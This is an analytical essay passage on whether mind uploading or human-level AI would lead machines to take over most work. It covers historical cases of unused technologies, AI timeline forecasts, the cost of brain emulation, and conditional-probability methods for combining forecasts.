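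Many people who think uploading will happen once it is feasible rely on the more general idea that somebody always builds what can be built. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) states a careful version of this idea, the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposes that as long as scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

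His reason is that progress in other fields makes neglected technologies easier to develop. Even if governments refused for a century to fund brain emulation, microscopes and computers would keep improving for other purposes, until a small team could do what would once have required a national programme.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone to develop, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continued. He also allows that someone might accept the conjecture but expect research to stop.

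If true, the conjecture supports the claim that uploading will become feasible, assuming it is physically possible, but not the claim that feasibility would lead to a transition. Bostrom says that obtaining a capability doesn't imply that people will use it in a particular way, or "even that it will be used at all". The conjecture also has no deadline, so it doesn't help forecast what will happen within thirty years.

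### Technologies that people left unused

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases in which people had a strong incentive to use a technology and held back. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three of them, which his colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated:

| Technology | What people gave up | What held them back |
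|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere | Benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year | Climate scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Bans, and safety rules that made US plants ten times as expensive to build |
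| Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Covid vaccines more than a month sooner | Medical ethics, which review boards enforced |

These cases show that people don't always use even a very valuable technology. Korzekwa thinks social norms were a large part of the reason. A drug company that had infected volunteers without permission might have lost its standing among doctors and even gone out of business. Regulators also tend to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

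Nuclear power also shows how opposition can make a technology more expensive. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper to build as engineers gained experience. Then regulations and protests reduced the number of new plants, so engineers learned less and costs rose. If governments restricted uploading early on, it might stay too expensive for Hanson's argument to apply.

But the cases are weaker evidence about uploads than they look. AI Impacts chose them because people had held back, so they can't show how often that happens. And none is a complete and lasting refusal. France built many reactors of the kind Italy rejected, researchers eventually ran a challenge trial for covid, and the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years once a taboo on the subject broke in 2006.

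Korzekwa's own main doubt is about who would have received the benefits. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps everyone a little, and a vaccine company might not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. In Hanson's scenario, the people who pay for a copy of an upload collect the return on it, so they would have a much stronger reason to push ahead than a company whose technology mainly benefits strangers. Uploads could also sell their work abroad. An uploaded lawyer could take clients from lawyers in almost any country, whereas a French nuclear plant doesn't put an Italian coal miner out of work if the two grids aren't connected.

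### Human cloning

Cloning is a closer test of the premise that a few willing people are enough. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, several people said they would clone a human, including a physicist, two fertility doctors and the Raëlians, a religious group. The Raëlians later claimed to have produced 14 cloned children but never let anyone test the children.

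At that time nobody knew how to do it. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, explains that the science has since improved a great deal. A team in Oregon cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018. Yet Greely, a law professor at Stanford, knew of no one who had tried to make a cloned baby since the Oregon result, or even announced a plan to. Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, confirms that nobody had succeeded by September 2026.

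Law explains only part of this. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning, but no binding ban applies worldwide. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how the United Nations tried for four years to agree on a treaty, then settled for an ambiguous declaration, which passed in 2005 by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, debated a binding ban from 2008 to 2011 without reaching a decision. Anyone determined to clone a person could have gone to a country that had never banned it.

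Greely calls the lack of attempts to clone humans a real mystery, since there are still grieving parents, ambitious scientists and self-absorbed billionaires who might want to. Perhaps cloning offers people very little. Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* quotes Greely as seeing "no good reason" to make human clones. A clone is a baby with someone else's genes, so it can't bring back a dead child or continue a billionaire's life. Doctors had hoped to use cloned embryos as a source of matching tissue, but they can now make similar cells from a patient's skin.

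Safety is another likely reason. The Chinese team needed about 80 cloned embryos to get six pregnancies and two live births. Human cloning is arguably feasible only in the weak sense that it would probably work after many failures, which few parents or doctors would accept.

The cloning case shows that it is possible for nobody to do something that a few people seem to want, even in a world of eight billion with no global ban. That should reduce our confidence in Hanson's third premise only a little, because a cloned baby earns nothing for twenty years, whereas a copied lawyer could begin to repay her investors within weeks. Gene editing shows that one person can be enough to start a practice, but also that widespread use may not follow. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first edited babies, three children in all, and went to prison for it, and the practice did not spread.

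### Bans and public opposition

Hanson expected a hostile reaction. Voters already object to genetic modification and to competition from foreign workers, so they might well object to machine-people who work for almost nothing. But he argued that a ban would only delay uploads unless there were a world government or a strong agreement between countries, because otherwise somebody would develop them in secret or in a country that allowed it.

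A team could hide one emulation in a laboratory, but a company that wanted to replace half a million lawyers would have to find clients, borrow money and enforce contracts. It could do little of that without courts and banks. Hanson's own account requires laws that let investors lend to a whole family of copies and refuse credit to any family with a member who has deliberately defaulted. So a government that can't prevent the first upload might still prevent the broad transition within its borders, unless its citizens could buy the same work cheaply and discreetly from abroad.

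The public might have good reasons for a ban. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that uploads might take all the income that Hanson expects humans to live on. If the uploads weren't conscious, nobody would then be left to enjoy anything. The reviewer at Slate Star Codex fears that employers would adjust their ems' minds until the ems had no thoughts except about work and wanted no others. Hanson asks readers to look at the em world from the point of view of its inhabitants, most of whom would be glad to work hard because employers had selected them for it, but this is unlikely to reassure voters who don't want such people to replace their grandchildren.

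Opponents could try to hold back the research before anyone can upload. Scientific American acknowledges a case for this but argues that the benefits of neuroscience and better imaging, which also help medicine, probably outweigh the risks for now. Geoengineering was easier to stop at an early stage because its experiments had few other uses.

Hanson would rather governments taxed uploads and compensated the people who lost out. In the example of the contract lawyers, a tax of $50,000 a year on each copy would raise the lowest wage a copy would accept from $30,000 to $80,000. Clients could then afford 187,500 lawyers, and if all of them were copies, the tax would bring in about $9.4 billion. The 100,000 human lawyers could each receive $94,000 a year without working. Any tax above $120,000 would make copies more expensive than humans and have the same effect as a ban. Hanson also warns that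 especially heavy taxes could turn uploads into a separate, resentful class with more reason to rebel.

He thinks delay would make matters worse. Computers would keep improving, so when uploads did arrive their numbers would grow faster, and the first few people to upload would have a bigger advantage over everyone else. That is a reason not to ban uploads, but voters might ban them anyway. Even if no ban can last forever, a forty-year ban would falsify a forecast that machines will take over most work within thirty years of the first cheap upload.

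## The other route: human-level AI without uploading

The broad transition could come through ordinary AI alone, so how close uploading is to being necessary depends on how likely that is. Let A be the arrival of human-level AI, and suppose that machines can't take over without either uploads or human-level AI. The chance of a broad transition in futures without uploading is then

P(Y|not X) = P(A|not X) × P(Y|A and not X).

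A forecaster might think there is a 90% chance of human-level AI this century even if uploading never works, and an 80% chance that it would then take over most work, so she would put the chance of a transition from humans to machines without uploading at 72%. She would consider uploading nearly necessary for that transition only if she thought human-level AI was almost impossible, or that hardly anyone would use it.

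### How near human-level AI is

Some forecasters expect human-level AI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's November forecasts. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

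Only the second milestone amounts to human-level AI, since an AI could be an excellent AI researcher and a poor lawyer. The second milestone is also stricter than most definitions of human-level AI. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, so reaching it might not affect nurses or bricklayers until someone built suitable robots.

Their most important evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. After eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, METR staff estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's Claude models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI's own help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

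Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure behind its estimate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR relied mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. The case for a doubling therefore depends on unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

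METR measured a speed, which doesn't tell us how far there is to go. To get dates, Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that people say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
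| Extend the trend in how much each rise in benchmark scores speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of an existing forecasting model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method applies conditional probability directly. The group's model generates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, which is how they interpreted METR's result. They then looked at when the milestone arrived in those futures.

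But three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model. The February date therefore comes from futures that the forecasters had considered very unlikely, and they haven't settled on why the model was wrong. The other dates are only partly independent support, since several also rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's data.

The group's dates have also moved a lot. It published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. By the end of that year it had moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, as The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,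 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' timelines had barely changed, and the large change followed in November. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but a date that moves by years in both directions within twelve months needs wide margins of error.

Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one appeared by the end of 2028, assuming nobody tried to slow down.

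### "No substantial deliberate slowdown"

Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their 2027 forecast. They don't repeat this assumption for the forecast about top experts, but it presumably applies there too.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 25%, the unconditional forecast is

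0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.475.

So the milestone could be likely under the proviso and slightly unlikely overall.

A slowdown is a real possibility. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast applies only if there is no slowdown, and that condition becomes less likely to hold if the forecast helps persuade people to support a pause.

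A slowdown matters to the broad transition mainly if it lasts. A two-year pause would invalidate a forecast for 2027 but make little difference to one for the century. Even with a ten-year delay, human-level AI would probably arrive well before human brain emulation, which Schons expects in the late 2040s at the earliest.

### How the order of arrival changes the link

Hanson's argument about wages assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI. If AI arrives first, it can take the jobs that uploads would have taken. A transition from humans to machines might still follow once uploading worked, but uploading would have done little to cause it.

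Some invented figures show what this does to the probabilities. Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of this century:

| What happens | Futures | Futures with a broad transition |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives, and uploading follows later | 500 | 450 |
| Human-level AI arrives, and uploading never does | 400 | 360 |
| Uploading arrives before human-level AI | 20 | 14 |
| Neither arrives | 80 | 0 |

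Uploading becomes feasible in 520 of these futures, and 464 of them have a broad transition, so P(Y|X) is about 89%. Without uploading, the figure is 360 out of 480, or 75%, which is 14 percentage points lower. But once AI has arrived, the chance of a transition is 90% whether or not uploading follows, so uploading can have caused the transition in at most 14 of the 824 futures that have one.

Whether uploading would change the economy therefore depends partly on whether it arrives first. In the 20 futures where it does, Hanson's argument applies and a transition follows 70% of the time. Those futures are only 2% of the possibilities, so an economic analysis limited to them, even if correct, would not cover the rest.

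The order also matters for the narrow transition. If AI already does most work, nobody needs to upload to keep a job, and investors have little reason to fund uploading. People might still upload to live longer, but if AI also improves medicine, Agar's objection will apply to more of them.

Research on emulation might even help AI to arrive first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would understand parts of the brain well enough to copy some of what makes it intelligent long before they could emulate the whole brain. AI companies could then use those parts, whether or not the result resembled a person. One reply accepts much of this but makes an exception for wiring maps, because they don't necessarily reveal how the brain learns.

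The size of this effect is disputed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a single-author 2026 memo, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. This estimate is an average based on past research, so it could be roughly right and still not reflect the danger, which comes from the rare project that discovers how the brain learns.

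### What an emulation would cost to run

The same memo discusses whether emulations could compete with AI if both existed. Its figures are rough, and the author worked them out with a lot of help from Claude, which also produced the appendices with most of the detailed calculations.

The memo estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. A straightforward program would need at least 400,000 because it would update each of the brain's 170 trillion connections 10,000 times a second, even though a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. A better program would update a connection only when a signal reached it.

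That would save so much calculation that memory, rather than speed, would become the main limit. The computer has to store the state of every connection, including the ones that are doing nothing. With what the emulation needs for learning, this comes to about 3.5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need

3,500,000 GB / 80 GB ≈ 44,000 chips,

which the author rounds to 40,000. The lower figures of 20,000 and 10,000 assume that engineers can also delete many of the weakest connections. Nobody has tested this on a realistic brain model, so the highest figure is the best supported of the three.

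At $2 per chip per hour, the middle figure works out to $40,000 an hour, the same as Schons's, but for a more detailed emulation that can learn. The memo suggests that it might run at up to five times human speed, which would reduce the cost of an hour's thinking to $8,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour.

Running much faster would be difficult, because all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. Each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, so at a hundred times human speed the computer would have a microsecond per step, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back. Hanson's much faster ems would therefore need very different hardware.

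Emulation compares even worse with AI. An AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulated expert would take several hours at $40,000 an hour. If the two documents are equally good, the emulation costs around a million times as much. Comparing what the same chips could do may be more useful. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies if future models each needed 100 chips. Even then, an emulation would have to be worth more than about 200 AI workers to justify its computer.

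Cheaper chips wouldn't close that gap, since they would make AI cheaper too. They would help emulations compete with people, who would already be competing with AI. The supply of chips would also limit emulations at first. The memo's author calculates that the equivalent of 40 million H100s, which the world is forecast to have by the end of 2026, could run 2,000 emulations, while Hanson imagines billions.

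Engineers might do better by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. The memo cites one estimate that the brain's useful thinking needs only about a thousandth of the computing power of a detailed emulation. If the price fell by the same factor, an emulation would cost about $40 an hour, low enough to compete with many workers. But the author doubts that a network could imitate a person faithfully for long. A person's next few seconds of behaviour are fairly easy to copy, but copying how their beliefs would change over years might require running the full emulation for years.

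The author also expects purpose-built AI to stay ahead of any imitation of a brain. Evolution had to build with cells and chemistry, and much of the brain does things irrelevant to office work, so a faithful copy would inherit many inefficiencies. This isn't a proof, but the conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. Even if the emulation needed only a tenth of the computing power the memo suggests, the computer running it could run 20 of the larger AI models instead.

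Emulations might keep a few roles that require a particular person, such as a dying company founder who wants to stay in charge. They might also matter if governments stopped AI development. The author guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for making AI safer, and a 10% chance that politics would allow a worldwide halt if they were, which makes 1% for both. The halt would also have to come after AI is nearly human-level, because the author thinks researchers need such AI to work out how neurons learn, but before AI has taken over the jobs. An earlier halt would leave emulation decades away.

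Some people who study the question think emulations would be more important than this. The case against emulation research described above assumes that a true human emulation would be very valuable, since it could make itself more intelligent and might then protect people from dangerous AI. The memo's author replies that small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, so making someone far more intelligent might change what she cares about. The disagreement is about whether such a person could be trusted, and the cost of chips doesn't settle that.

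### How soon uploading could follow AI

Human-level AI would probably make uploading feasible sooner. It could design the experiments and trace the neurons in the scans, which now take people so long to check. But someone, or some robot, would still have to grow cells and slice tissue. The memo estimates three steps that have to happen more or less in sequence:

| Step | Time | What AI can't easily speed up |
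|---|---|---|
| Work out the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature |
| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each scan takes weeks, and a mistake means another attempt |
| Prepare and scan a human brain | 2–4 months | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

These figures total 7 to 20 months. The author gives about six months as a very optimistic minimum and thinks more than a year is realistic. Researchers might also want to try the method on monkeys first. Checking that an emulation still behaves normally after a year could also take a long time.

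A fast schedule also requires money and equipment. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months about four times as many. The author estimates that the fastest version would cost around $10 billion. AI might make this easy to afford, but someone would still have to want an upload enough to pay for it when AI could already do the work.

A sufficiently intelligent AI might find a quicker method, though the author considers this unlikely because any method has to extract petabytes of information from tiny structures spread throughout the brain, and no known way of doing so leaves a living brain unharmed. Accurate simulations might replace some of the experiments with neurons, but at least one batch of experiments would probably still be needed to check the simulations. The estimate of a year is a reasonable guess about known methods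 rather than a physical limit.

If it is roughly right, the arrival of human-level AI should move forecasts of uploading much earlier. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 might think uploading possible in the early 2030s, well before Schons's date. The feasibility of uploading and the arrival of AI are therefore closely linked. If uploading becomes feasible soon, human-level AI will probably have arrived already, and that is the case in which uploading has the least effect on who does the work.

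### From capable AI to a transition

Even after a company built human-level AI, the transition would require the company to deploy it and other organisations to adopt it and give it most of their work and decisions. Releases already lag behind training. The Anthropic models behind METR's estimate include several that the company finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released when METR published its results. An AI that could do almost any job might do AI research inside the company for months before any other employer could use it.

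Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the later steps will take longest. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. They don't treat this delay as permanent and want researchers to find out how to make testing faster.

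*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, divides the process into three stages, which are the development of new AI methods, the building of applications with them and the adoption of those applications. Each stage has its own timescale, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. Machines might then take over the work while people still made the decisions, as Caplan expected with obedient ems.

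Kapoor and colleagues also have doubts about capability. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that a superhuman AI researcher didn't exist at the time, but weaker evidence about 2027. It doesn't conflict with METR's estimate, which was for well-specified tasks.

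People who expect a faster transition think that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism. The obstacles probably differ a lot between jobs. A drug company can't skip a trial that the law requires, however capable its AI is. But if an accountancy firm is slow to adopt AI, its clients can move to a new firm that employs almost nobody, so competition would force the change even if the old firm never reorganised. How many jobs could be replaced this way depends on how many have legal protection, and voters might well demand more protection once people began losing work.

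How much these delays matter depends on the forecast's deadline. Human-level AI could arrive in 2028 and machines could take over most work by 2055, which would make Lifland and colleagues about right on capability and Narayanan and Kapoor about right on adoption. In that case, a forecast that the broad transition would happen within thirty years of human-level AI would come true, but a forecast that it would happen within five would fail, even though the technology worked from the start.

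A forecast that readers discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten treats AI's ability to do jobs separately from its actual use in them. It gives a 25% chance that by 2027 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs. According to one commenter's summary, the forecaster also sees a 50% chance that such AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of its arrival. The chance of both is 12.5%. These estimates don't imply that the forecaster should be willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028, although the commenter argued that they do. The AI has only a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, and even if it does, employers could make most of the change in the 2030s.

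## Combining the condition and the link into one forecast

An unconditional forecast requires three estimates under the rule of total probability: the chance that the condition holds, the chance of the outcome if it holds (the link), and the chance of the outcome if it fails.

### One forecast from three probabilities

Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. A forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that uploading becomes feasible by 2100. She sees a 30% chance of a broad transition by then if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Her forecast of the broad transition is

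0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

The second product is zero for the narrow transition, so her forecast is 18% if she also thinks there is a 30% chance that large numbers of people will upload if they can.

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made a forecast of this kind in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He put the chance of AI that could automate scientific research by 2100 at about two thirds. If it arrived, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, replaced by digital people, misaligned AI or something else. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least about one third for something close to the broad transition. His overall probability could be higher, because this figure leaves out futures in which humans lose that role without such AI.

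### Which input matters most

The forecaster can raise each of her probabilities by ten percentage points to see what happens:

| Change | Broad transition | Narrow transition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 18% |
| Uploading feasible: 60% to 70% | 27% | 21% |
| Transition if feasible: 30% to 40% | 32% | 24% |
| Transition if not feasible: 20% to 30% | 30% | Can't change, because it is zero |

Feasibility affects her forecast of the broad transition least because she thinks that transition is almost as likely without uploading as with it. If she raised her probability that uploading is feasible from 10% to 95%, her forecast of the broad transition would rise only from 21% to about 30%, while her forecast of the narrow transition would rise from 3% to about 29%.

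The last two rows are not fully independent. If she becomes more confident that ordinary AI will take over most work, she should usually raise her forecast for futures with uploading too, since ordinary AI will also be available in those futures. Raising both by ten points brings her forecast of the broad transition to 36%. Her opinion of ordinary AI therefore affects that forecast more than any of her beliefs about brains.

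*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on work its author did with Rajashree Agrawal, proposes a more general way to rank inputs. It uses mutual information, which measures how much learning about X would reduce uncertainty about Y:

I = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))].

The sum covers the four combinations of X and Y happening or not. If X and Y are independent, every logarithm is zero, so the result is zero. With the forecaster's figures, learning for certain whether uploading will become feasible would remove about 22% of her uncertainty about the narrow transition, but only about 1% of her uncertainty about the broad one. She should therefore read neuroscience if she wants to forecast the narrow transition, but spend her time on AI if she wants to forecast the broad one.

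Breaking a forecast into parts can also expose an inconsistency. In the essay's example, an expert first guesses that an event has a 10% chance. She then estimates the chance of a related event, and the chance of the first event if the related one does or doesn't happen. Together, these estimates imply a 13% chance for the first event. She has to change at least one of her figures to make them consistent, but the mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong.

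### Adding dates

A forecast for the whole century leaves out when uploading arrives. To include the dates, take each year in which X might happen, multiply its probability by the chance that Y follows soon enough, and add up the results:

P(Y by year t) = Σ P(X in year s) × P(Y follows within t − s years).

A second forecaster is less confident about feasibility but more confident about the link. For simplicity, she allows only three possible dates for uploading. She thinks the narrow transition has a 30% chance of following within 10 years, 60% within 30 years and 80% within 50 years.

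| Uploading becomes feasible | Probability | Years left before 2100 | Chance that the transition follows in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 20% | 50 | 80% | 16% |
| 2070 | 20% | 30 | 60% | 12% |
| 2090 | 10% | 10 | 30% | 3% |
| Not by 2100 | 50% | – | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **31%** |

The same method gives 18% by 2080. If uploading arrives by 2100, the chance of a transition by 2100 is 62% (0.31 / 0.50), although she expects 80% within 50 years of its arrival. These two values of P(Y|X) differ only because one has a fixed deadline and the other counts from the arrival of uploading.

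The table assumes that the lag doesn't depend on the date. Hanson's argument against delay suggests that the lag would be shorter for later uploads, because they would run on cheaper computers and multiply faster. If uploads that arrived in 2090 had a 60% chance of leading to a transition within ten years, the total would rise to 34%.

The sum also includes only transitions that come after uploading, which is enough for the narrow transition. For the broad one, the forecaster would have to add the futures in which machines take over and uploading arrives later or never.

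### Why median dates don't add up

Adding the median lag to the median date for uploading can give the wrong median date for the transition. The second forecaster gives uploading a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, with a median date of 2070 if it does. She thinks the transition will more likely than not follow within 30 years of uploading. Adding 30 years to 2070 suggests at least an even chance of a transition by 2100, but her actual figure is 31%, because the sum ignores the 50% chance that uploading doesn't arrive by then. If it never arrives in those cases, her chance of a transition never reaches 50%, and there is no median date.

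Adding the two medians can give the wrong answer even when both steps are certain to happen. Suppose uploading has a 60% chance of taking 10 years and a 40% chance of taking 100. The transition then takes another 10 or 100 years with the same probabilities, however long uploading took. Each step has a median of 10 years, so adding the medians gives 20. But the total is 20 years in only 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6). It is 110 years in 48% of cases and 200 in the other 16%, so the median is 110.

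The sum of the medians would be right if the two delays always rose and fell together. It can be too late if most of the likely delays are long and a few are very short. Technology forecasts more often have the opposite shape, with a most likely date fairly soon and a long tail of setbacks. For these, the sum tends to be too early.

### Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation

With more than a few uncertain dates, it is easier to let a computer generate thousands of possible futures and count the results. Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo simulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built one for the first human emulation. Each run of the model draws the following at random:

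| Input | What the model draws |
|---|---|
| Detail required | A level of detail, usually close to the electrical behaviour of individual neurons; this sets the computing power needed |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold increase equally likely |
| Price of computing | A curve fitted to a random sample of past prices, on which progress eventually levels off |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Any time within 30 years |
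| Time to develop the scanner | Centred on 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to learn how to turn a scan into a working model | A wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

In one run, research might start in 2030, scanning might take 12 years and the neuroscience 35, and a big enough computer might become affordable in 2058. The scanner would then be ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2065. Emulation needs all three, so it arrives in 2065, the latest of the three dates.

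Teams can work on the three problems at the same time, so the model uses the date when the slowest is solved instead of adding the delays together. Needing all three solutions still lowers the odds considerably. If each problem had an independent 50% chance of being solved by 2060, the chance of solving all three by then would be only 12.5%. In Sandberg's model, the scanning and neuroscience dates aren't independent, because both are counted from the same starting point.

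After 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064. Sandberg also tried another set of historical prices and a version in which computing never stops getting cheaper:

| Version | Runs in which emulation ever arrives | Median date among those runs | Middle half of those runs | All runs with emulation by the median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 80% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 40% |
| Other price data | 49% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 25% |
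| No levelling off | All, eventually | 2115 | 2101–2129 | 50% |

The version with the other price data has an earlier median than the main version, but only 37% of all its runs have an emulation by 2074, compared with 40% by 2064 in the main version. Its median is earlier because it excludes runs in which computers never become good enough, and many runs that were slow in the main version fail in this one.

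The third version looks like the most generous assumption but gives the latest date, because a curve that never levels off has to follow the long-run trend in prices, which was slower than the progress after 2000. The choice of curve moves the median by half a century, and the historical data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. Sandberg calls much of the model a combination of his own guesses and recommends taking its predictions "with a great deal of salt".

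All three versions also assume that emulation can work. If brains do something that computers can't reproduce, or scans can't capture what matters, more computing power won't help. Sandberg leaves this possibility out because he doesn't think anyone can estimate its probability, and it doesn't affect the date if emulation is feasible, but it matters a lot for an unconditional forecast. If a reader thinks there is a 75% chance that emulation can work, her forecast under the main version is a 30% chance of an emulation by 2064 (0.40 × 0.75). The first forecaster's 60% would be the wrong number to use here, because it was the chance of feasibility *by 2100* and already allows for slow progress.

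The simulation also bears on the link, because the order in which the requirements arrive affects how much the first emulation costs to run. In the 56% of runs where computing arrived last, it costs between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg thinks emulations start to compete with human workers at around $1 million. If neuroscience or scanning arrives last, computers may already be so cheap that $1 million runs hundreds of copies on the first day, or billions in extreme cases.

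A single figure for the link averages over these situations. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a transition when computing arrives last and a 55% chance otherwise. The average is about 30%, as in the first example, which is too high for the first case and too low for the second. By 2026 computing no longer looked likely to come last, since a large data centre could probably run a simple human emulation if anyone knew how to build one. A forecaster with these figures should have moved her estimate of the link towards 55%, even if she still expected emulation at the same date.

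### Later estimates

More recent dates for a human emulation vary even more than Sandberg's. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the 173 forecasters on the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median of November 2073 in October 2025, with a range from 2042 to 2207. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median dates were about 2045 for emulating the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

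The Metaculus date is close to Sandberg's, but this is weak confirmation because some of the forecasters may have relied on his work. The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know more about brains, but only 7% of the general group and 12% of the memory specialists replied. The respondents answered in 2024, before forecasts of human-level AI moved much closer, so they may have expected too little help from it. The 60 years between their mouse and human dates also isn't necessarily the median time they expect between the two, because subtracting one median from another doesn't generally give the median difference.

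We can use the survey to estimate the probability that Sandberg left out. Its participants gave a median chance of about 40% that someone could in theory create an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. With that figure, Sandberg's main version gives a 16% chance of emulation by 2064 and at most a 32% chance that it ever happens. These estimates are probably too low, because engineers could combine a scan of a dead brain with recordings from living ones.

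Metaculus also has forecasts for the link. If someone emulates a human brain by 2100, the median forecast is that at most about 94,000 people will upload in any five-year period, with a range from 649 to 17 million. That median is well short of a narrow transition. The median forecast for the cost of the first emulation is $7,620 for each hour it experiences, which few people could pay for long. Only 52 and 41 people answered these two questions, but their forecasts suggest that the 30% in the first example is high.

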